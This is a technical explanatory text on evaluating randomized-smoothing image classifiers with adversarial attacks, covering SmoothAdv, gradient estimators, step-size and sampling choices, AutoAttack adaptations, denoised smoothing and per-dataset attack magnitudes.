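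The attack can draw new noise at every step, as the pseudocode above does, or reuse the same draws throughout. In SmoothAdv training, where the attack supplies altered images for the network to learn from, Salman and colleagues reuse the same m draws because they expect this to stabilise the attack. However, the attacker may then find a perturbation that works for those draws and few others. With m = 4, for example, the perturbation only has to fool the network on four noise patterns, while PREDICT will use thousands of different ones. Drawing new noise at every step avoids this problem but makes the attack's direction vary from step to step.

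### An estimator that needs no gradients

Salman and colleagues also tried an unbiased estimator based on Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian variables. It expresses the gradient of the average probability without any gradient of the network:

∇E[F(x + δ + u)_y] = E[(u/σ²) · F(x + δ + u)_y]

The attacker multiplies each noise pattern by the probability the network gives to the correct label under that noise, then averages the results. The average points towards noise patterns that leave the correct label likely, so the attacker moves the opposite way. This method saves the time and memory needed to run the network backwards. It also works when F returns only ones and zeros, so an attacker could use it on the votes themselves and avoid the softmax substitution.

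The resulting attack was nevertheless weak in Salman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. They suspected that the estimates varied too much from one batch of noise to the next. They did not measure this, but a rough calculation supports their suspicion.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and 90% of hard votes going to the correct label, each correct vote contributes a vector of length ‖u‖₂/σ², or about 111, since ‖u‖₂ is about σ√3072. By the bound in the previous section, the score Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, which limits the true gradient's length here to about 0.35. Averaging 128 copies reduces the random error only to about 9, roughly 26 times the largest possible gradient. Reducing the error to the size of that gradient would take about 90,000 copies per step, and more than four million on ImageNet, where images commonly have 224 × 224 × 3 values.

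Backpropagation is far more efficient than Stein's formula because it gives the slope for each of the 3,072 pixel values from every noisy copy of the image. Stein's formula uses only one number from each copy, so the attacker needs many copies to estimate the 3,072 slopes.

Subtracting a constant from F can reduce the variation without biasing the estimate, because the noise averages to zero. In the CIFAR-10 example, subtracting 0.9 from every vote cuts the number of votes required from about 90,000 to about 9,000. That is still far more than the plug-in estimator needs, but it suggests that attacks of this kind could do better than the poor result here. Salman and colleagues call this an interesting direction for future work.

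### Searching for the nearest adversarial image

Projected gradient descent searches for the image with the highest loss within a distance ε of the original. Salman and colleagues also combined the SmoothAdv gradient with decoupled direction and norm (DDN), an optimiser that Rony and colleagues introduced in 2018. DDN searches for the closest image that the classifier gets wrong.

At each step, DDN moves the perturbation along the normalised gradient and then sets its length separately. It shortens the length slightly if the current image fools the classifier and increases it slightly otherwise. The search therefore moves back and forth across the decision boundary while the direction improves. Salman and colleagues start with a length of 1 and change it by 5% per step. The step size also starts at 1 and falls to 0.01 by the last iteration.

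One DDN run can give the accuracy under attack at many values of ε. If the smallest successful perturbations for four images have lengths of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4, the accuracy is 75% at ε = 0.5 and 25% at ε = 1.0. PGD would need a separate run for each value.

The method suits smoothed classifiers less well than ordinary networks, because it checks at every step whether the current image is adversarial, and that check is unreliable when m is small. A wrong result changes the length in the wrong direction. The number of steps also limits which lengths the method can reach. After ten changes of 5%, a length that began at 1 lies between about 0.60 and 1.63, so a ten-step run cannot find an adversarial image at a distance of 0.3 even if one exists.

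Salman and colleagues used DDN only to produce training images, and ran it for two to ten steps, fewer than in the original DDN paper. They used SmoothAdv with PGD to measure the accuracies under attack that they report, so their results don't show how DDN would perform as a test of a finished smoothed model.

### The debt to expectation over transformation

Averaging over random changes inside an attack predates SmoothAdv. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted to make adversarial objects that would keep fooling a classifier when photographed from different angles and in different light. Ordinary adversarial images often stop working after small changes of this kind. In their method, expectation over transformation, the attacker samples some transformations at each optimisation step, applies them to the current image, and differentiates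 through them.

One test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, altered so that the classifier would assign each to a randomly chosen wrong class even after random rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and added Gaussian noise. The classifier returned the chosen class for an average of 96.4% of the transformed versions. Another test used a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface. In 100 photographs, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong class 16 times and a turtle twice.

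If the only transformation is added Gaussian noise, this becomes an attack on noisy copies much like those above. The formula still differs from SmoothAdv, because Athalye and colleagues take the logarithm first and average afterwards:

maximise E[log P(t | transformed image)] − λ · E[distance]

Here t is the wrong class the attacker wants. A penalty for visible changes, set by λ, replaces the fixed limit ε. The order of operations is the same as in the averaged loss.

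Athalye and colleagues raise the probability of a chosen wrong class, while Cohen and colleagues lower that of the correct one, so the logarithm emphasizes different copies in each formula. With two classes and the three copies from the earlier example, the push under the targeted formula is proportional to p_i. About 60% of it goes to copy 1, 40% to copy 2 and under 1% to copy 3. The copies furthest from the target class get the largest push, which suits an attacker who wants the turtle to look like a rifle from every angle. Changing a majority vote requires only about half the copies, so SmoothAdv's emphasis on copies near the decision boundary is a better fit for that goal. The averaged loss suits neither purpose because most of its push goes to copies that are already misclassified.

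Salman and colleagues describe the averaged loss as a search for a noise-robust adversarial example of the base network. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 paper about images that fool several networks at once, interprets its own noise-averaging attacks similarly. Although those attacks used only Gaussian noise, their images also remained adversarial under other image transformations more reliably than images from standard attacks did.

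The difference between the formulas matters for anyone using existing software. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a library of attacks and defences, describes an expectation-over-transformation wrapper that averages a classifier's predictions and gradients over random transformations. Averaging loss gradients gives every copy equal weight, so an attacker who uses such a wrapper with Gaussian noise and the usual cross-entropy loss increases the average loss. To run SmoothAdv, the attacker must average the probabilities before taking the logarithm and differentiate the result.

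### Whether SmoothAdv only corrects a mistake

One of the four reviewers of Salman and colleagues' NeurIPS 2019 submission wrote that the new objective "seems simply like correcting a bug from Cohen's work". Another said that the attack was very closely related to expectation over transformation and that the paper needed to cite it.

The first complaint is right that the change is small, since it takes only one line of code. Calling the old loss a "bug" is less fair to Cohen and colleagues, who had acknowledged that it was a substitute for the attacker's real objective. The correction is also incomplete, because SmoothAdv still replaces votes with probabilities and ignores which rival class wins. But a small change to the formula can make a large difference to the attack, as the three-copy example shows. An evaluator who kept the old loss could have kept adding noise samples without ever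 targeting the vote.

After the authors replied, the second reviewer accepted that their modification of expectation over transformation was significant and might look obvious only in hindsight. Both reviewers raised their scores to 7, although the one who had complained of a bug did so mainly because of the paper's alternative proof of the certified radius. The conference version by Salman and colleagues still does not cite *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, though it cites two later papers by Athalye. That earlier paper is the source of the broader idea, but it does not contain the particular order of averaging and taking the logarithm that makes SmoothAdv an attack on the smoothed classifier.

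## Setting the attack's effort and checking that it was enough

SmoothAdv maximizes the right loss, but a search that is too short or too noisy still misses adversarial images and makes the model look more robust than it is. The measured robustness depends on the attack's step size and its number of steps, restarts and noise samples, and on how many votes the defender uses for each prediction.

### Steps and step size

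Salman and colleagues attack finished models with T = 20 steps of size 2ε/T, and Gao and colleagues also use 20 steps. With this step size, the attack can travel a total distance of 2ε, so it can reach the edge of the allowed ball in half its steps and use the rest to move along the edge. A fixed step size doesn't scale with ε. Cohen and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.1 on ImageNet, which is only just enough to reach the edge at ε = 2. At ε = 0.25, the attack reaches the edge by the third step, and each later step is 40% of the radius, which is too coarse to settle on the best direction.

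A single step is usually too few. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) compared a one-step attack with 20-step PGD on smoothed classifiers that learn each class from one example image. PGD was more effective, especially at larger perturbation sizes. Each PGD step was one twentieth as long as the single step, so the attack could reach the edge of the allowed region only by moving in a straight line. Steps twice as long (2ε/T) might have lowered the accuracy further.

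Adding steps helps only up to a point. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes against networks trained to resist attacks. The loss tended to level off below the values that their own method reached. That method, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size during the search:

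1. Start with a step size of 2ε.
2. In a run of 100 steps, review progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last review and that review left the step size alone.
4. After each halving, go back to the best image found so far.

Across 43 networks built to resist l∞ attacks, APGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, and the fixed-step version of PGD that was most often the strongest reduced it to 54.84%. A sensible fixed step size therefore comes close to APGD on average, though APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks.

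The step-size comparison used ordinary networks, whose loss an attacker can compute exactly, but the loss of a smoothed classifier can only be estimated. If the correct-label probability varies across noisy copies with a standard deviation of 0.4, the mean of 128 copies is typically off by about 0.035. Late in the search, one step may change the true mean by less than that, so whether APGD halves its step size would depend partly on sampling error. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing losses on one fixed batch of noise while drawing new noise for the gradients.

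Gradients can also be rounded to zero. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 network with raw scores so large that rounding turned almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient into zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing the scores by a constant left every label unchanged and made the measured robustness much more accurate. The same problem occurs in SmoothAdv when the network's top probability rounds to 1 for every noisy copy. It is worth counting how often the gradient is exactly zero before trusting a high accuracy under attack.

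### Restarts

A restart repeats the search from a different random point in the ball, in case the first search found only a weak attack. Salman and colleagues do not list restarts among their five main hyperparameters. Restarts may matter less for smoothed classifiers than for ordinary ones, because averaging over noise smooths out small bumps in the loss, but this is easy to check with a run of ten restarts.

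In high dimensions, starting from a random point lengthens the path the attack must travel. Nearly all the volume of a 3,072-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so a uniformly random start is already almost ε from the center, in a direction that probably doesn't help the attack. The best point on the surface is then about 1.41ε away. A total path of 2ε is long enough to reach it but leaves little distance for corrections.

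Restarts also make it easy to count the classifier's chance failures as successful attacks. If PREDICT abstains on an altered image half the time, a single call fairly scores it as a failure 50% of the time. An evaluator who makes ten such images and calls PREDICT once on each will see at least one failure 99.9% of the time. The fair procedure is to choose the most promising image using one batch of noise, then run PREDICT on it once with fresh noise.

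### Noise samples

Salman and colleagues tested the effect of m by attacking Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models with m = 1, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 128, using 20 steps each time. The models had noise levels of 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and the plotted accuracy at each magnitude is that of the best model. With m = 1, SmoothAdv was weaker than base PGD. As m rose, accuracy under attack fell towards the certified curve, and they saw no noticeable further improvement in the attack beyond m = 128.

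A levelling-off is expected because sampling error shrinks as 1/√m. Going from 1 copy to 128 cuts the error in the gradient by a factor of about 11, while going from 128 to 512 only halves it and takes four times as much computation. Once increasing m stops making a difference, the precision of the gradient no longer limits the attack, but a poor step size or the use of softmax probabilities in place of votes still could.

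The figure of 128 comes from these CIFAR-10 models and should be tested before it is used for other datasets. The plot shows only the best model at each magnitude, so it could hide a noise level at which the attack needed more samples. Larger noise probably requires more samples. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) tested smoothing against an attacker who also alters the training images. The attacker averaged the loss over 8 noise draws that stayed fixed for 20 steps, and the paper notes that this made the attack much less effective at large noise levels.

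Sampling also helps attacks on other randomised defences. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) added averaging over random draws to an existing attack with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The modified attack succeeded more often than the original on two randomised CIFAR-10 defences. Both versions use momentum, so the averaging is the more likely reason for the improvement.

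With a fixed number of gradient computations, an attacker who takes more steps must use fewer noisy copies of the image per step (m). For example, 2,560 gradients allow 20 steps with 128 copies, 80 steps with 32, or 320 steps with 8. If the attack draws new noise at every step, errors partly cancel between steps, so 80 steps with 32 copies may be no worse than 20 steps with 128. A very small m is risky, though, because each step's direction then depends on only a few random copies.

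### Prediction votes and forced abstention

With more votes, PREDICT needs a smaller lead in vote share to avoid abstaining, which counts as an error. If only two labels receive votes and α is 0.001, PREDICT returns the correct label only when that label's share reaches the level below. The last column gives the image's distance from the decision boundary at that share, assuming a flat boundary and σ = 0.5.

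| Votes n | Share needed | Distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 55.3% | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 51.7% | 0.021 |
| 100,000 | 50.5% | 0.007 |

With 100 votes, an attacker can make PREDICT abstain about half the time by moving the image to within 0.22 of the boundary, without crossing it. Salman and colleagues saw this effect when they varied the number of votes, n, while keeping the attack at m = 128. Accuracy under attack rose with n because the classifier abstained less.

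With few votes, an attacker can also easily force abstentions inside the certified radius, a weakness that Cohen and colleagues point out. The earlier image, with σ = 0.5, has a vote share of 0.9 and a radius of 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce the share to 0.61 at worst. At that share, g still returns the correct label, but PREDICT abstains about 87% of the time with 100 votes and almost never with 1,000.

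Accuracy under attack can therefore fall below certified accuracy without contradicting the proof. Suppose CERTIFY uses 100,000 votes per image and certifies 420 of 1,000 test images at radius 0.5, so certified accuracy is 42%. The evaluator then attacks at ε = 0.5, but PREDICT uses only 100 votes per image. If PREDICT abstains on 60 of the 420 certified images, labels the other 360 correctly, and labels 20 of the 580 uncertified images correctly, accuracy under attack is 38%.

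When both procedures use α = 0.001, the expected number of wrong labels among the 420 certified images is less than one. Several wrong labels therefore point to a bug, such as a mismatch in σ or pixel scale. It is best to report abstentions and wrong labels separately, since a single error rate would hide the wrong labels.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a stricter guarantee for anyone worried about forced abstention: certify the radius within which the correct label keeps a clear lead. In the two-class case, the radius that preserves a share of at least q is

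R_q = σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(q))

PREDICT almost never abstains on 100 votes when the true share is 80%. For the image above, R_q at q = 0.8 is 0.5 × (1.28 − 0.84) = 0.22, about a third of the ordinary certified radius.

Some evaluators drop the abstention rule and take the label with the most votes. The classifier then no longer abstains when the lead is narrow, but near the boundary its answer changes from one run to the next. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) deals with this by attaching a probability to each adversarial image. At level 0.8, for example, the practical classifier must return something other than g's original label in at least 80% of runs. With 100 votes, this requires a wrong-label share of roughly 54%, a little beyond the boundary.

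### What the attack costs

For each image, the attack computes 2,560 gradients, and PREDICT then runs the network up to 100,000 more times (the default in Salman and colleagues' experiments) to collect votes. Each gradient needs a forward and a backward pass, which together take about as much computation as three ordinary runs, so the attack is equivalent to about 7,700 runs. Collecting 100,000 votes takes about 13 times as much computation as the attack.

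Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 samples on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, the attack's gradients take about one second per image and the votes take 15. For the full test set of 10,000 images, the votes alone take nearly 42 hours at each value of ε. Doubling the attack's steps or noise samples adds only about one second per image, so an evaluator can usually do so.

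One can save more computation on the votes by starting with 1,000 per image and continuing to 100,000 only if PREDICT abstains. Each extra test adds a chance of error, so the permitted α should be split between the tests. Most images are far enough from the boundary to need only the first round, although an attack pushes more of them close to it. Restarts multiply the gradient computation but not the number of votes, as long as only the chosen image goes to PREDICT.

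### Four checks on the search

**If the attack's effort was enough, more effort should not lower the accuracy.** The evaluator doubles T, m and the number of restarts, first separately and then together, on the same images. If accuracy falls from 52% to 45%, the first search was too short, and the longer one may be too. Small changes can be noise, since the standard error of a 50% accuracy is 2.2 points on 500 images, the size of the ImageNet subset that both Cohen's and Salman's groups used. It is therefore better to check which individual images' outcomes changed. A stable accuracy is only partial evidence that the search was enough, because Croce and Hein's loss curves also levelled off at values that another method exceeded.

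**A very large ε should bring accuracy to chance or below.** For CIFAR-10, ε = 28 is large enough. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so every image is within 0.5 × √3072, or about 27.7, of the same uniform grey image. An attacker could therefore replace every test image with the grey one. The classifier would return one label for all of them, or abstain, and be right on at most 10%. If accuracy under SmoothAdv is still 40% at ε = 28, the search is failing. The usual causes are a step size that didn't grow with ε, vanishing gradients, or code that discards the perturbation. Accuracy that rises with ε by more than sampling error is another sign of a failed search.

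**SmoothAdv should find more adversarial images than base PGD**, because base PGD doesn't account for the vote over noisy copies. If it finds fewer, the SmoothAdv run probably has too few noise samples, as at m = 1 in Salman and colleagues' tests. It may also use the wrong σ or take the logarithm before averaging instead of after. Smoothing with very little noise is an exception, because the noisy copies are then close to the altered image and the two attacks have nearly the same target. An image should count as correct only if it is still classified correctly after both attacks.

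**Other attacks should not do better.** An attack without access to gradients has less information, so it should succeed less often. If it succeeds more often, the gradients are probably misleading, a problem called gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found such a case in a randomised defence that kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of attacks. Attacking the defended model directly made poor progress. Images altered to attack a related model that averages its outputs raised the defended model's loss further.

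### Running AutoAttack on a smoothed classifier

AutoAttack combines two forms of APGD with FAB, which looks for the nearest adversarial image, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, and it reduced the accuracy of 13 of them to more than 10 points below the published value. Its main advantage is that it needs no tuning, which makes it a natural fourth check.

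AutoAttack has a version for randomised models, which *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) describes as APGD with two different losses, each averaged over 20 random draws. On defences that randomly transform the image, this version did worse than standard AutoAttack, which did much worse than a plain gradient attack that averages over the randomness.

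One reason the paper gives is that each attack usually stops at the first misclassification. If a randomised model misclassifies an altered image 30% of the time, it has a 97% chance of making at least one mistake in ten evaluations, and the first mistake stops the attack. The model still has a 70% chance of classifying that image correctly on a fresh evaluation. A longer search might have found an image that it nearly always gets wrong.

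Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed this rule in the *AutoAttackFix* code for their work on diffusion-based defences. They evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy, which they report raises the attack's success rate by up to 10 percentage points. The defect matters less for a smoothed classifier with n = 100,000 noise samples, because its label hardly varies except close to the decision boundary. It matters more if the evaluator lowers n to speed up the attack.

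The name "expectation over transformation" isn't enough to identify which attack someone ran, because papers use it for different kinds of averaging. *Less is more*, a study of AutoAttack's components, uses it for averaging the adversarial loss, which on a smoothed classifier gives the averaged-loss attack rather than SmoothAdv. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses it for averaging the classifier's output.

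A safer way is to wrap the smoothed classifier as a single model and pass that to AutoAttack. For each image, the wrapper averages the softmax probabilities over m noisy copies and returns their logarithms as logits. The cross-entropy of these logits is exactly the SmoothAdv loss, so running APGD on this loss is SmoothAdv with an adaptive step size.

APGD's other loss, the difference of logits ratio, compares the correct label's score with the highest score among the wrong labels, which SmoothAdv's loss does not. It divides the difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose the average probabilities are 0.42 for the correct label, 0.38 for the top wrong label and 0.20 for the rest. One step would change the first two to 0.39 and 0.35, and another would change them to 0.40 and 0.41. SmoothAdv would take the first step because it lowers the correct label's probability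 more, but the prediction would stay correct. An attack that compared the two labels would take the second, which makes the prediction wrong. Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between the losses on l2-robust networks, so the benefit may be small.

### Attacks without gradients

Maho and colleagues attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers using only the labels the classifiers return. On 200 validation images, they ran three attacks, HSJA, SurFree and RayS, with up to 2,000 queries each. They needed perturbations at least 30 times longer than the certified radii.

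That factor of 30 is weak evidence about how loose the certificates are, because it mostly reflects how hard it is to search with labels alone. Gradient attacks do far better. Cohen and colleagues used one to break 53% of their certified ImageNet images within twice the certified radius, although with a different model and noise level. Maho and colleagues also used a shortcut that made their distances at the 80% level somewhat too long. They counted an image as meeting that level only if 80% of the individual votes were wrong, when about 54% would have been enough with 100 votes.

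Their most surprising result is that fewer votes made the classifier harder to attack. Salman and colleagues found the opposite, but their attacker uses the votes differently. All three label-only attacks locate the boundary by binary search, using the label to decide whether to move closer or further away. With few votes, the label near the boundary is random and the search ends in the wrong place. HSJA is affected most because it then estimates the boundary's direction from that point, and it sometimes crashes when every test image there gets the same label. RayS depends less on the binary search and was less affected.

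A SmoothAdv attacker computes the gradient from separate noisy copies and doesn't use the defender's votes, so a small n doesn't hinder the search. It only adds abstentions, which count against the defender. The protection that Maho and colleagues measured therefore holds against an attacker who sees only labels, but not against one who has the network. If a label-only attack fails after n is lowered, that doesn't show the model is robust.

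### Attacks that use the certificate

An attacker can run CERTIFY as well. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses certificates to find adversarial images close to the original. If an image has a certified radius of 0.3, the attacker can skip smaller steps because they cannot change the label. If the search finds a mislabelled image at distance 1.0 whose wrong label has a certified radius of 0.2, the attacker can move that image almost 0.2 back towards the original and keep the wrong label. The new distance is about 0.8, and the attacker can certify again from there.

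Cullen and colleagues report that their attack produced the smaller perturbations 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median length by more than 10%. An improvement of that size suggests that ordinary searches fairly often fail to find the nearest adversarial image. Like DDN, the attack gives a distance for each image, so it covers many values of ε at once. However, it needs a lot of computation because every certificate takes many runs of the network.

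*Shadow Attack*, from *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), makes large but smooth and natural-looking changes that take an image outside its certified region, and the altered image receives a certificate for the wrong label. Such images can be a problem for a deployed system, but they don't affect accuracy at a fixed ε, because the l2 length of the change is far outside the range being tested.

### Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser

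A developer who doesn't want to train a network on noisy images can put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. For each vote, the system adds Gaussian noise, removes it with the denoiser and classifies the cleaned copy. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, can serve as the denoiser. The denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier f, and the certificate stays the same because Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows any base classifier, including a random one.

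Adding a denoiser changes the attack, because the gradient has to pass back through it. Skipping that step and applying the classifier's gradient directly to the pixels can give a poor direction, because this assumes the denoiser preserves every change to the input, when its purpose is to remove some of them.

An example with two directions shows the loss. Suppose the correct-label probability, measured at the denoiser's output, falls at a rate of 3 along direction A and 2 along direction B, and the denoiser passes on 10% of a change along A and 90% of a change along B. The rates at the input are then 0.3 and 1.8, so the attacker should move almost entirely along B. The shortcut uses the output rates, so its step favours A and lowers the probability at about two thirds of the best possible rate. With thousands of directions, the loss could be far greater.

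Differentiating through the denoiser takes a lot of computation. If the denoiser cleans an image in one pass, each gradient involves one additional network. If it takes 50 passes, the usual 2,560 gradients require 128,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, and the computer has to store or recompute the intermediate results. If the denoiser also draws its own random numbers, the attacker's average over m copies has to cover that variation too.

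Because these attacks take so much computation, evaluators are tempted to cut back on the settings that decide whether the attack works. For example, in tests of diffusion-based purification, a related method that cleans an image before classifying it, Liu and colleagues' correction to AutoAttack gained up to 10 points just by judging each image 20 times instead of once. The fourth check is especially useful for a denoised smoothed classifier. If images made on an ordinary noise-trained network fool the classifier more often than a direct attack does, the gradients through the denoiser are suspect.

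### The checks applied to two evaluations

*Smoothed Inference for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds a vote to networks that already have other defences, including random noise in their weights. It reports 60.4% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, 11.7 points above the best earlier result. An appendix compares base PGD with two attacks that average over noise, one in the style of Salman and colleagues, using the same number of gradients for each attack.

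The third check fails here. At every budget, the SmoothAdv-style attack left accuracy higher than base PGD did, and its curve flattened out at that higher level. Anyone who ran only this attack and looked for a plateau would have wrongly concluded that the attack was strong enough. This may be partly because equal budgets leave SmoothAdv with few steps or few noise samples, and partly because several of the paper's best configurations add little or no noise to the image itself, so base PGD optimizes almost the right objective.

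The paper's explanation of why random noise helps is another reason for caution. It analyses a simple linear classifier facing an attacker who sees only one draw of the noise. That single draw tilts the attacker's gradient away from the best direction, which wastes part of the allowed perturbation. An attacker who averages many draws recovers most of this loss, so a defence that works for this reason depends partly on the attacker using a small number of draws, m.

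The evidence for the fourth check is better. The model held up against images transferred from another network and against NAttack, a black-box attack, and the paper takes these results as evidence against misleading gradients. Even so, it is safest to treat 60.4% as an upper bound until someone attacks the full system with many more noise samples and also averages over the weight noise.

*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much an attack's strength can depend on what the attacker knows. The system uses a second network, the selector, to choose a noise level σ for each image. The weaker of the paper's two attacks runs PGD on the base classifier alone, while the stronger one also uses the selector and its chosen σ.

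With the right settings, the new system did better than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 under the weaker 200-step attack. Its accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could target the selector. The first check would have missed this drop because it tests only the search that the evaluator chose to run, and even 2,000 steps of the weaker attack would not have targeted the selector.

Hase and colleagues then protected the selector by running it on many noisy copies and taking the median of its answers. The drop became smaller, and this version still beat ordinary smoothing in a test with 500 PGD steps. But the attack may also have become weaker, because a sample median depends on only one or two copies, which makes the gradient through it much noisier than the gradient through a mean. An attack that uses a mean in place of the median while it searches, and is then scored on the real system,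 would help show whether the drop shrank because the defence was stronger or because the attack was weaker.

Certified accuracy is less useful than usual for judging this case, because the standard certificate assumes one fixed σ, and an attacker who influences the selector can change it. Hase and colleagues therefore look for the worst certificate over the noise levels the selector might choose, but for practical reasons they compute it at only three of those levels. The result only approximates a lower bound, so an attack that appeared to break it would not necessarily indicate a bug.

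## Choosing the attack magnitude for each dataset

A test shows how models differ only if ε is not so small that nearly every model keeps its accuracy, or so large that every model's accuracy falls close to zero. The useful range depends on the dataset. Gao and colleagues ran SmoothAdv at four magnitudes on each of four datasets, including GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes.

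| Dataset | Image size | Magnitudes ε |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, one channel | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, three channels | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 |
| GTSRB | 32 × 32, three channels | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 |
| ImageNet | 256 × 256, three channels | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 |

They don't explain their values for the three colour datasets, but these values match those Salman and colleagues used in SmoothAdv training on CIFAR-10. For MNIST they chose larger values because "its one-channel images generally require stronger attacks". They left out other magnitudes because these gave similar results.

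### Testing the one-channel explanation

The number of pixel values does affect what a given ε means. If an attacker changes each of d pixel values by the same amount a, the perturbation has length a√d. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a perturbation of length ε therefore allows an even change of

255ε/√d

grey levels per pixel value. For an uneven perturbation, the same formula gives the root-mean-square change. The table assumes that ε refers to pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and that ImageNet pictures measure 224 × 224.

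| ε | MNIST (d = 784) | CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 18.2 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 45.5 | 23.0 | 3.3 |

At the same ε, an MNIST attack changes each pixel value about twice as much as a CIFAR-10 attack and 14 times as much as an ImageNet attack. Matching the per-pixel changes of the CIFAR-10 tests would require MNIST magnitudes of about 0.13 to 1.0. Gao and colleagues instead used larger magnitudes for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, and their largest MNIST attack changes each pixel value five times as much as their largest CIFAR-10 attack.

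Having one channel doesn't require a larger ε either. Suppose we copy a greyscale digit's channel three times to make a colour image, and the network averages the channels before classifying. To have the same effect as before, the attacker must make the same change in all three channels, which multiplies the length of the perturbation by √3, or about 1.7, so the one-channel version is easier to attack at a given ε.

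If MNIST does need larger magnitudes, the reason must be in the images. The digits are light strokes on a dark background and come in ten simple shapes, so a classifier can keep the classes far apart. Photographs of cats differ from photographs of dogs in subtler ways. We would need to measure whether this difference outweighs the effect of MNIST images having fewer pixel values.

### Measuring how far images have to move

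The most direct measurement is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes a model wrong on each image. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) measured this in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, while studying attacks that tamper with training images. The figures below come from their comparison models, trained with noise on clean data. For each test image, they ran PGD against the smoothed classifier for 100 iterations at various distances between 0.01 and 10, and recorded the smallest distance at which the attack succeeded. The last column gives the mean certified radius for the same class, counting the radius as zero for images that the model mislabelled or abstained on.

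| Dataset and class | σ | Mean distance needed to fool the model | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 8 | 0.25 | 3.27 | 0.90 |
| MNIST, digit 8 | 0.5 | 3.64 | 1.48 |
| MNIST, digit 8 | 0.75 | 3.96 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ship | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, ship | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.63 |

At the same σ, the MNIST attack needed a perturbation more than 1.8 times as long as the CIFAR-10 attack did. The difference is larger per pixel value, at about 30 grey levels for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10 when σ = 0.25. Gao and colleagues were therefore right to test MNIST at larger magnitudes, but the number of channels is not the reason.

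The dataset also affected the mean distance more than the noise level did. Tripling σ from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the mean distance on MNIST by only 21%, so the same set of magnitudes can work for MNIST models at all three noise levels.

These distances are a rough guide. They cover one class per dataset, with 200 test images of the digit 8 for MNIST and 100 of ships for CIFAR-10. Ships may be easier than the average CIFAR-10 class, since the σ = 0.25 models labelled about 86% of them correctly, while Cohen and colleagues' model at that noise level was 77% accurate over all ten classes. The networks also differ between datasets. The MNIST models are small convolutional networks, and the CIFAR-10 models are 20-layer residual networks.

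The attack used 20 noise samples for each MNIST image and 10 for each CIFAR-10 image, far fewer than the 128 at which Salman and colleagues stopped seeing improvement. Each recorded distance is an upper bound on the true minimum, and a more thorough search would probably find shorter perturbations on both datasets.

The MNIST magnitudes of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 5 leave a gap between 2.5 and 5, and the measured mean distances of 3.3 to 4.0 all lie within it. Accuracy probably falls fastest somewhere in that gap, but a test at those four magnitudes would show only that accuracy was higher at 2.5 than at 5. Adding 3, 3.5 and 4 would show where the fall happens.

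### How large ε = 5 is on a handwritten digit

The length of a typical MNIST image gives another sense of scale. Gao and colleagues list a mean pixel value of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081. The mean of the squared pixel values is the sum of the squares of these two numbers, so a typical image has a length of

√(784 × (0.1307² + 0.3081²)) ≈ 9.4

An attacker with ε = 5 can therefore make a change more than half as long as the image. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding image length is about 28.5, so the largest magnitude, 2, is only 7% of the image's length.

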